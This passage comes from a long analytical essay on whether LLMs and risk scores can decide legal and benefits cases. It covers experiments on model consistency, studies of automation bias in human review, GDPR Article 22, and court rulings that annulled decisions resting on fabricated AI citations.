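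The judges also seemed reluctant to apply the damages cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law, as the researchers defined it, required it in 46%. Of the judges, 23 of 33 reached the expected answer when it gave the woman full compensation, but only nine of 28 did when it capped her damages. The sample is too small to prove that the cap was the reason, but two of the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Supreme courts in 14 states have also struck down such caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court rejected its state's cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment.

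Some departures were mistakes, though. Of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 said the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. That is an error even under a flexible standard. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might have caught it in a real case.

GPT-5's perfect score in 200 runs is weaker evidence than correct decisions by 200 judges would be, because the same model answered eight closely related questions 25 times each. In that experiment, a fictional colleague who had fallen ill had already found the facts, and the war-crimes appeal also came with agreed facts, so neither experiment tests fact-finding. In Nora's case, the equivalent would be to tell the model what she earned, who paid the rent and why she still shared a house with Paul.

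The materials in both experiments included the relevant statutes and precedents, so no one had to find the law. The car-accident file described Kansas law as it was before 2019. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had a cap, its answer was yes each time. That was correct for the experiment but would have been a serious error in a live case. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, found that OpenAI's models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes. A court could reduce this risk by connecting the model to a current database, but the court would still have to apply the version of the law in force when the events happened.

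Other models' scores on the car accident case varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%, slightly below the judges.

GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have missed these errors.

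### Asking the same question again

The car accident is a fairly easy legal question, at least under Wyoming's rule. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested harder questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 federal appeals in which a judge had dissented and used an LLM to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They asked three models 20 times which side should win, using the settings that should have made the answers least random.

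A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the others. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. The cause is uncertain, but the companies' servers may do the arithmetic in slightly different orders, which changes how the numbers are rounded.

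A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from run to run. Judges had also disagreed about these cases, so an answer that changes between runs isn't necessarily wrong.

Someone who loses by chance still has a fair complaint. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, after he decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. A court could instead run the model 20 times and treat a split of 14 to six as a sign that a person should decide. Posner would prefer that a person decide close cases, and said in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

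Asking a model the same question again won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), researchers gave several models the American law school admission test five times. The test covers reading and logic, and each question has one right answer. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times to 97% of the questions in the official test. On a larger set of questions, the leading models typically repeated their wrong answers all five times.

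### Changing the wording

Some judges have asked LLMs what ordinary words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, did so in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He argued that models learn from so much everyday text that they can help predict how people use a word.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways for each dispute. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the customer was *not* covered. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

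These results make the models look worse than they would be in a court. Many of the models were small, they had to answer without reasoning first, and one of the wordings asked whether they disagreed that someone was not covered, a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave consistent answers to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. With the simplest wording, and after the researchers adjusted for its bias, its answers correctly predicted what most ordinary people thought in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

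Other studies had similar results. Purushothama and colleagues describe one in which Choi tried 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions, and another in which Waldon and colleagues steered a model's answers with small edits to two questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden found that models' answers about the American constitution were highly sensitive to wording and to counterarguments.

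A judge who asks an LLM for a neutral opinion may therefore influence the answer through the wording of the question. The judge could also try several wordings and, without meaning to cheat, stop at the one that gives an answer he or she likes. Courts could guard against this by fixing the wording in advance and testing several variants, including ones that each side proposes.

### Newer models and real cases

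Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is smaller but remains. Posner and Saran changed GPT-5's instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still scored 100%. This was only one change of wording, on a question that was easy for the model.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 questions about ten contracts, asking each one 12 times and varying the order and number of questions. The model gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of the questions, and that answer was correct on 21 of them.

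*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which also promotes a rule-based alternative to LLMs, tested models on eligibility rules. The leading models were right in all 43 scenarios under one set of rules. Under another, which had exceptions nested three deep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% and GPT-5-mini 75%. Opus's score rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name, so two claimants with identical facts could get different rulings a month apart without any change in the law. Ordinary rule-based software avoids this problem where the conditions are fixed, as with the 50-cent reduction in Nora's benefit.

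These newer tests don't include the kind of question that appeal judges disagree on, so they don't establish how stable current models are in hard cases.

Tests on real cases are also scarce and mostly involve older models. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test of 500 appeals, the three main models agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time. Low agreement is unsurprising because the judges themselves had disagreed. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous. It disagreed with the court half the time, but eight cases are too few to draw strong conclusions about accuracy.

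*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public contracts. GPT-4.1's rulings looked professional at first glance, but the examiners found flawed reasoning and citations of provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. The models had to write complete rulings, which made this a fuller test than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska. But GPT-4.1 is also the model that got Wyoming's rule wrong every time, so its results may reveal little about GPT-5.

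In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude that LLMs aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. That conclusion seems too broad when the task is to apply a clear rule to agreed facts, but it is reasonable when the rule's meaning is disputed, where the evidence that LLMs perform well is much weaker.

Posner and Saran are preparing a study of real cases, *Artificial Appellate Courts*, in which LLMs simulate panels of appeal judges. They expect the results to be harder to interpret than those of experiments. There is often no agreed right answer, and the judgment may have been in the model's training data. Most disputes also settle before a court publishes an opinion, so published cases are an unusual sample.

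### Whether strict adherence to the law is better judging

GPT-5 kept closer to the stated law than the judges did. Formalists and realists disagree about whether this made it a better judge.

A formalist would say that it did. Legislatures decide whether to cap damages, and a trial judge who avoids a cap because it seems unfair has overruled them. People can also plan around a published rule more easily than around a judge's sense of justice. Posner and Saran suggest that formalists could cite the New York bail study, in which an algorithm predicted missed court dates better than judges did. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. The algorithm did better partly because it assessed only the risk of flight.

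A realist would answer that judges were right to consider public safety, and that departures like this prevent absurd or cruel results. Realists can add that South Dakota has its standard only because the state's Supreme Court rejected the place-of-accident approach in 1992, as Wisconsin's did in 1965. A formalist can accept that a state's highest court may change its own precedents and still deny that a trial judge may ignore them.

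Posner sides mostly with the realists. GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as the law students did. Posner and Saran argue that if no one would want law students to be judges, the model must be a worse judge than the professionals.

This doesn't follow. Students may be unfit to judge because they have never run a trial or questioned a witness, and still be better than judges at applying a precedent to agreed facts. The argument also depends on the assumption that the judges departed from precedent out of wisdom. Some may have been in a hurry, since three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision.

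Another problem with realist judging is that judges often don't disclose it. None of those 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If sympathy influenced them, neither the parties nor a higher court could have challenged it. The two judges who invoked public policy to avoid the Kansas cap acted more defensibly, because the driver could have appealed on that point.

Posner and Saran think this secrecy also explains why LLMs are formalists. The models learn from published opinions, in which judges say that the law required the result and leave out whatever else moved them. Developers might one day train a model to copy judges' actual decisions as well as their written reasons. Its decisions would then depend partly on sympathy, but its explanations would cite only the law, and Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept this. They would limit AI judges to low-stakes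 disputes where rules apply mechanically, and let human judges review the results.

The two camps disagree less when the law itself tells the official to consider someone's circumstances. Under the Australian waiver rules, even a strict formalist has to take account of Nora's rent arrears and her mother's dementia. Posner and Saran's two experiments don't show whether an LLM would give such facts proper weight, because both were designed so that sympathy was legally irrelevant. A model could do well in both by ignoring hardship and still decide the waiver badly. To find out, an agency would have to test the model on cases where hardship is supposed to change the result.

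## Whether human review changes machine decisions

If an LLM gave too little weight to Nora's rent arrears and her mother's dementia, a human reviewer is supposed to notice and correct the result. Proposals to let AI draft or decide first depend on this. But a reviewer with full power to overrule a machine may rarely use it.

Suppose an official receives a draft decision that Nora was a member of a couple and owes $2,100. To review it properly, the official needs time to read the file as well as the draft. The file has to include the original documents, because a summary by the same system may leave out the same facts as the draft. The official must also know the law on couples well enough to recognise a bad argument. And disagreeing mustn't carry a penalty. If officials can accept a draft with one click but have to write a page to reject it, they have a reason to accept drafts they doubt.

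Outsiders can't easily tell whether review is working, because reviewers who change very little may be careless, or the machine may be good. The share of drafts that AAA-ICDR's arbitrators change would therefore be useful to know but not conclusive. Frequent agreement can also be a coincidence. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances from 2021 to 2023, and the city's risk tool recommended simple release in 88% of them. A judge who ignored the tool and ordered simple release in every case would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

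### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can accept a wrong decision or reject a right one. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 30, but also wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, adding about 29 errors. After the review, about 59 decisions are wrong instead of 50. The agency could truthfully report that its reviewer had changed almost 50 decisions, which could be mistaken for evidence of vigorous oversight even though the review increased the number of errors.

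Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

If 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong, human review reduces the total number of errors only when the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors must therefore reverse no more than about 2% of the correct decisions.

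The same reviewer can be a great help with a bad machine and do harm with a good one:

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 |
| 10% | 100 | about 87 |
| 5% | 50 | about 59 |
| 1% | 10 | about 36 |

This supports Volokh's argument that human review can make a good system worse. It also means an agency can't test its reviewers once and then rely on the result after the supplier improves the model.

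However, the table counts all errors equally. Suppose the 20 errors that the reviewer corrected were demands for money that people didn't owe, and the 29 new errors were real debts that the reviewer cancelled. An agency that considers a wrongful demand twice as bad as a missed debt should still want the review, even though it increases the number of errors.

### Judges who see risk scores

Most of the evidence on how judges respond to machines comes from risk scores in criminal cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research on how well the tools predict, whether they predict better than judges, and what happens to judges' decisions when they see the predictions. These questions need separate answers, since even a very accurate score can't improve decisions if judges ignore it.

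The tools predict moderately well. In studies of six pretrial tools, the area under the curve, a common measure of predictive accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Roughly, this means that if you picked one defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who didn't, the tool would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons with judges have had mixed results, and the New York bail study is among the most favourable to the algorithm.

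Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges had increasingly deferred to the tool.

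The strongest evidence is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by a team that included Kosuke Imai and James Greiner of Harvard. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of bail hearings. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violence. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

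*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The researchers could calculate the recommendation even when they didn't show it, so they could compare it with the decision in both groups. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
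| Signature bond where the formula favoured cash bail | 57% of 344 cases | 48% of 335 cases |
| Cash bail where the formula favoured a signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from 70% to about 76%, so most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate for hearings in which the judge didn't see it.

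When the formula recommended cash bail, the commissioners overruled it almost half the time and chose a signature bond instead. This seems to have spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail, meaning bail for people who wouldn't have got into trouble if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, as would following Llama 3, an older LLM that they asked to decide from the same data. But seeing the score didn't make the commissioners' own decisions significantly more accurate.

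*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners who saw defendants' risk scores were stricter with people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime. They gave signature bonds to 45% of them, compared with 58% among commissioners who didn't see the scores. Yet 28% of defendants in the group with scores were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't differ significantly either.

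Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score may have distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and bail itself may have deterred only about 5% of defendants from misconduct. If so, judges would have achieved little even if they had used a perfect score perfectly, so the trial isn't good evidence that judges are bad at using advice.

The trial may also understate the score's influence, because the same commissioners decided cases with and without it. A commissioner who sees the score in half of the hearings may start to apply similar criteria in the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how design choices like this can affect a judge's response to a score.

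A trial of the same tool in Utah had a similar result, but in the opposite direction. The judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, from a short file that included a paragraph or two by the arresting officer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 9,855 cases, the judges were much harsher than the tool. When the tool favoured release without bail, judges who hadn't seen its recommendation demanded cash about 80% of the time, and judges who had seen it still did so about 72% of the time.

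The score was stricter than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. Both groups of judges moved slightly towards the score but otherwise kept to their own practice. Whether the Utah judges decided better with the score depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues calculate that the score looks more useful if you consider cash bail a serious harm in itself, because the score made the judges less harsh.

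A study by Angelova and colleagues, described in the *Man and Machine* review, suggests that access to the full case file helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. Some of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. They seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating details of the alleged offence. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

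Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these findings should calm fears that judges defer too much to machines. Their conclusion is fair for risk scores, but it may not apply to LLMs. An LLM's draft ruling can include three pages of reasons, while a risk score of 5 out of 6 comes with none. A judge who disagrees with the draft has to find something wrong with its reasons or write a better ruling.

### Officials who get advice from LLMs

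*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on the effects of wrong advice. In the study, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Some saw no advice, while the others saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

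On the 35 questions that sometimes came with wrong advice, the results were:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38% right | 73% right | 18.5% right |
| Easy questions | 75% right | 85% right | 30% right |
| Hard questions | 22% right | 68% right | 13% right |

Caseworkers who received wrong advice did worse overall than if they had guessed. The result for easy questions is the most worrying, because three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, while most caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did not.

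The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%, so they would have gained about 20 percentage points by copying it. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, and they didn't follow a good chatbot noticeably more often than a bad one. At the rates in the table's first row, if a chatbot were right in 950 of 1,000 such cases, these caseworkers' final answers would be right in only about 700.

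That comparison puts human reviewers at a disadvantage. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and the typical answer took less than 40 seconds, so they lacked the materials and time that proper review requires. The caseworkers also advise claimants rather than decide claims, and few were very familiar with the questions. An experienced official with the rulebook open might do much better. But 37% of the participants failed an attention check, and tired officials with a long queue of cases may be similarly inattentive.

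Reviewers can also miss a problem because the machine's output omits it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in aviation and similar work have overlooked problems that an automated system didn't flag, and have also acted on its bad advice. In Nora's case, an official might carefully check every sentence of a draft and still never learn about the clothes in the spare room. The report adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

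Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built an LLM tool that drafted questions for officials to send to unemployment claimants and their former employers. In a Colorado trial, eight officials with authority over claims worked on past cases, using the tool in some weeks but not others. Senior staff then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

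All eight officials called the tool useful and said they needed to edit its drafts. But it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance, and the senior staff saw no clear improvement in quality. They tended to prefer the LLM's unedited questions to the ones officials had sent when the claims were first decided, by 54% to 31%, though there were only 90 comparisons. The officials in the trial may have been better or more careful than usual.

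The tool may have made officials more consistent. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and their questions improved to about the level of their colleagues'. The model was small and is now old, and a stronger one might have helped everyone. Even so, the trial is a good reason not to treat officials' praise for a tool as evidence that it improves their decisions.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment so far, had a more encouraging result. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to get an LLM assistant with specific training, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3% more in a district with a typical share of these judges. Appeals fell slightly. The specific training also led judges to use the assistant more to improve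 their own text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

These judges chose when to ask for help, so the experiment measured how useful an assistant was rather than how well judges review machine decisions. Falling appeals are also weak evidence of accuracy, since many people who wrongly lose never appeal. Neither the Colorado trial nor the Pakistani one deliberately gave decision-makers flawed drafts to see how many they would catch. A court that wants judges to sign AI rulings needs that figure and the share of good drafts they would make worse.

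### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law already has to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the right Huq questioned, to avoid decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

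Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an obvious way round it is to have someone click "approve" on everything. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture isn't enough.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked about her score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

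The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The EU court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the woman would then have to ask the bank to explain a score it hadn't calculated and probably didn't understand.

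Under the judgment, the test is what determines the result rather than who formally decides. If a European benefits agency scored every claimant and its officials cancelled almost every claim with a high score, the score could be the decision, even though an official had signed each letter. The formula's recommendations in Dane County would not count as decisions under this test, because the commissioners rejected so many of them.

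Many systems will fall in between, and the court didn't set a percentage. Agreement rates alone can't settle the question, because an official who reads every file may still agree with an accurate system 98% of the time. A better test would be whether officials change their decisions when they see the score. An agency can measure this only by hiding the score in some cases, as the Dane County trial did.

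### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely far too much on human review. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. In his view, officials feel safe adopting a bad tool because someone is checking it, and when the tool harms people, the agency and the supplier can avoid accountability by pointing to the reviewer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that reviewers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases.

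Experiments support his worry about false reassurance. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding a human reviewer removed the usual gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer did very little, though among Black liberals it removed only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate.

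Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping as a description of judges, who often overruled the scores in Wisconsin and Utah. But frequent overruling doesn't show that the judges were right to overrule, and the Los Angeles caseworkers were poor at telling good advice from bad. An agency shouldn't assume its reviewers are any better until it has tested them.

Green proposes something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The first stage is sensible and would expose many weak plans, but the second is a less reliable safeguard because the fairness experiments suggest that voters may be satisfied with cursory human review.

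### Designing better review

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewing official read Nora's file and record a provisional answer before seeing the machine's draft. If the two answers differed, a second official would look at the case.

Suppose a machine gets 5% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, an official gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in five cases, and they will disagree in 140. If a second official reviews the disagreements and settles 80% of them correctly, 28 of those cases will still be wrong. Adding the five shared mistakes gives 33 errors in total, compared with 50 for the machine alone and 100 for the first official alone.

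A person still has to decide all 1,000 cases, so the machine improves accuracy but doesn't save any work. Officials and machines may also find the same cases difficult, and they would then agree on more than five wrong answers. An agency with a large backlog might use this method only for a random sample and for decisions that could cause someone to lose their home.

An easier remedy is to change what reviewers see. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can check the advice against it. They are less hopeful about general warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, because there is little evidence that such warnings work, and they might make people distrust correct advice too. Confidence scores could direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if the scores are lower when the machine is wrong. They help less when people and machines make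 the same kinds of mistake.

An agency can also test its reviewers by secretly adding drafts with known answers to their queue. Wrong drafts would measure the share of errors reviewers catch, and correct drafts would measure the share they wrongly reverse. The agency needs both numbers to tell whether review is reducing mistakes. It would have to intercept the test cases before they affected anyone, and use the results to fix workloads and training instead of punishing reviewers who disagree with the machine.

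This is easy for payslips but harder for the question of whether two people are a couple, which may have no agreed answer. The agency could still test whether officials had read the file. It could give them a draft wrongly stating that no evidence suggests a separation, along with the landlord's letter about the spare room, and count how many sign it.

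## Who answers for a ruling made with AI

An official who signs a draft without reading the file has still made the decision in the eyes of the law, even if an LLM wrote every word. Suppose the agency demands $2,100 from Nora, she takes out an expensive loan to pay it, and it then emerges that she and Paul had separated. Five duties arise:

- *Owning the decision.* Someone has to be the person whose decision it legally is.
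- *Giving reasons.* Someone has to tell Nora why she lost.
- *Correcting errors.* Someone has to cancel the debt.
- *Facing discipline.* If anyone was careless or dishonest, they should answer for it.
- *Compensating harm.* Someone should repay the interest on Nora's loan.

When AI contributes to a ruling, these duties usually fall as follows:

| Duty | Ruling by a judge | Decision by an agency | The AI supplier's part |
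|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the decision | The judge who signs | The official who signs, or the person the statute names | None |
| Giving reasons | The judge | The agency | Can describe the tool, but not justify the ruling |
| Correcting errors | The same judge or an appeal court | The agency or a tribunal | Can repair the tool for later cases |
| Facing discipline | The judge | The official | May lose the contract |
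| Compensating harm | Often nobody | The agency, if the law allows a claim | Depends on the contract and liability law |

Ownership is the easiest duty to assign because a statute can name someone. But that person may know nothing about Nora's case and so be unable to give her reasons for the ruling or notice a mistake in it.

### The Quebec award

The fullest judgment on delegating a decision to AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a company that provides residential care, claimed about $1,225,000 from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. The authority refused to pay in 2021. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and Osman's association, ARIHQ, gave notice almost three years later. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot,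 held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim as out of time.

To support his own reasoning, Jeanniot cited a law article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. He had cited the arbitration award to show that a contract could set a 30-day limit, but the nearest real match was a labour case about a 30-day limit set by statute.

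Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because Quebec law doesn't let contracts change limitation periods. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court reviewing an arbitration award can't correct the arbitrator's legal errors, and Jeanniot's result was at least defensible because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice within 120 days.

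Their second argument was that he hadn't followed the agreed procedure, which is a ground for annulling an award. Sheehan accepted it, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators, so they were entitled to a decision by him.
2. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.
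3. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects their opinion and nobody else's.
4. An arbitrator therefore can't hand over the reasoning to a third party or a machine.
5. All the authorities behind Jeanniot's reasoning were fictitious, so he had probably delegated his authority and given up checking the result.
6. This breach was serious, because a party could reasonably believe that a proper look at the law would have made him reconsider.

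The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard of proof applied and that the false references met it. On 22 April 2026 he annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

He didn't ban AI, and wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used it only minimally or on a less important issue. He also left open whether, on appeal or judicial review, a correct or reasonable decision could stand despite such a breach, since the court can then examine the decision itself.

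The fifth step is the weakest. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. He has an interest in saying so, but five false references are as consistent with his account as with an award written entirely by a machine. If his account is true, he delegated the legal research but not the decision.

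Sheehan could have annulled the award on a narrower ground. Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons, and an award whose legal authorities are all invented comes close to giving none. That ground would not have required guessing how Jeanniot used his software.

### The test for human assistants

Judges and arbitrators had help long before LLMs. Sheehan accepted that they may use clerks, research assistants, translators and notes prepared by the lawyers. Canadian law also lets tribunal members consult colleagues. Drawing on a 1992 Ontario appeal judgment, he said that other people may help with drafting as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasons and keeps control of them. The underlying question is whether the decision-maker exercised their own judgement.

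This test is easy to apply to software that only displays information. Canadian immigration officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to view applications. The Federal Court rejected complaints about it because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. The health authority relied on these cases, but they didn't help Jeanniot, because Chinook contains no AI and writes no reasons.

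An LLM's draft is harder to assess. Suppose three officials each sign a decision that Nora was a member of a couple. The first read the file, reached a conclusion and had an LLM write it up. The second started with the LLM's draft, compared it with the file and agreed. The third just signed. The first official clearly exercised judgement and the third clearly didn't. Whether the second did depends on whether they would have rejected the draft if the evidence had pointed the other way. Even an honest official may not know whether they would have, because automation bias easily goes unnoticed.

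LLMs also make different mistakes from clerks. A clerk who can't find a precedent will normally say so, whereas an LLM may invent one. The law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that a judge's ordinary checks don't catch fabricated authorities because they look like law. A clerk is also bound by the court's secrecy. Sheehan warned that a decision-maker who types confidential material into an AI tool may breach the secrecy of deliberations, whatever the tool writes.

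Courts in other legal systems would apply slightly different tests to an award like Jeanniot's. Mayer Brown notes that in France only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a court could annul an award that AI had really decided. In England, the losing side would also have to show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. Osman would have had an argument for this, because another arbitrator had ruled differently on the same issue.

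### Annulling the ruling or deciding again

India's Supreme Court is much stricter than Sheehan. Its judgment of 2 July, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), concerned a Mumbai tribunal that had opened insolvency proceedings against a corporate guarantor of another company's loan. The tribunal quoted six precedents. Three of the citations didn't exist, and the other three led to real judgments that didn't contain the quoted paragraphs. The bank said its lawyer hadn't supplied any of them. An appeal tribunal then repeated the list without noticing the errors.

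The Supreme Court held that a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if even an iota of hallucinated material enters the process, whether or not it affected the result. This rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but the parties bear the consequences of a breach. The bank apparently hadn't cited anything false, yet it had to start again nearly two years after it won. The same would happen to someone with an irrefutable case if a judge added one invented precedent to a footnote. Sheehan's approach of weighing the seriousness of the breach is less predictable but fairer to the side that did nothing wrong.

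In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa avoided starting over. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one, and an acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench) ordered that they stay. In March 2026, the judge made that order enforceable while the father tried to appeal.

Shortly before the hearing of the father's challenge to enforcement, his lawyers listed discrepancies in the acting judge's second judgment. The court counts 11, but its table contains 12. Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. Five paragraphs referred to a case that didn't exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The acting judge had attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, but both sides agreed that she hadn't supplied them.

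On 31 July, all three appeal judges upheld the enforcement order. Two declined to discuss AI. Justice Opperman, writing separately, called AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because that judge hadn't yet had a chance to explain.

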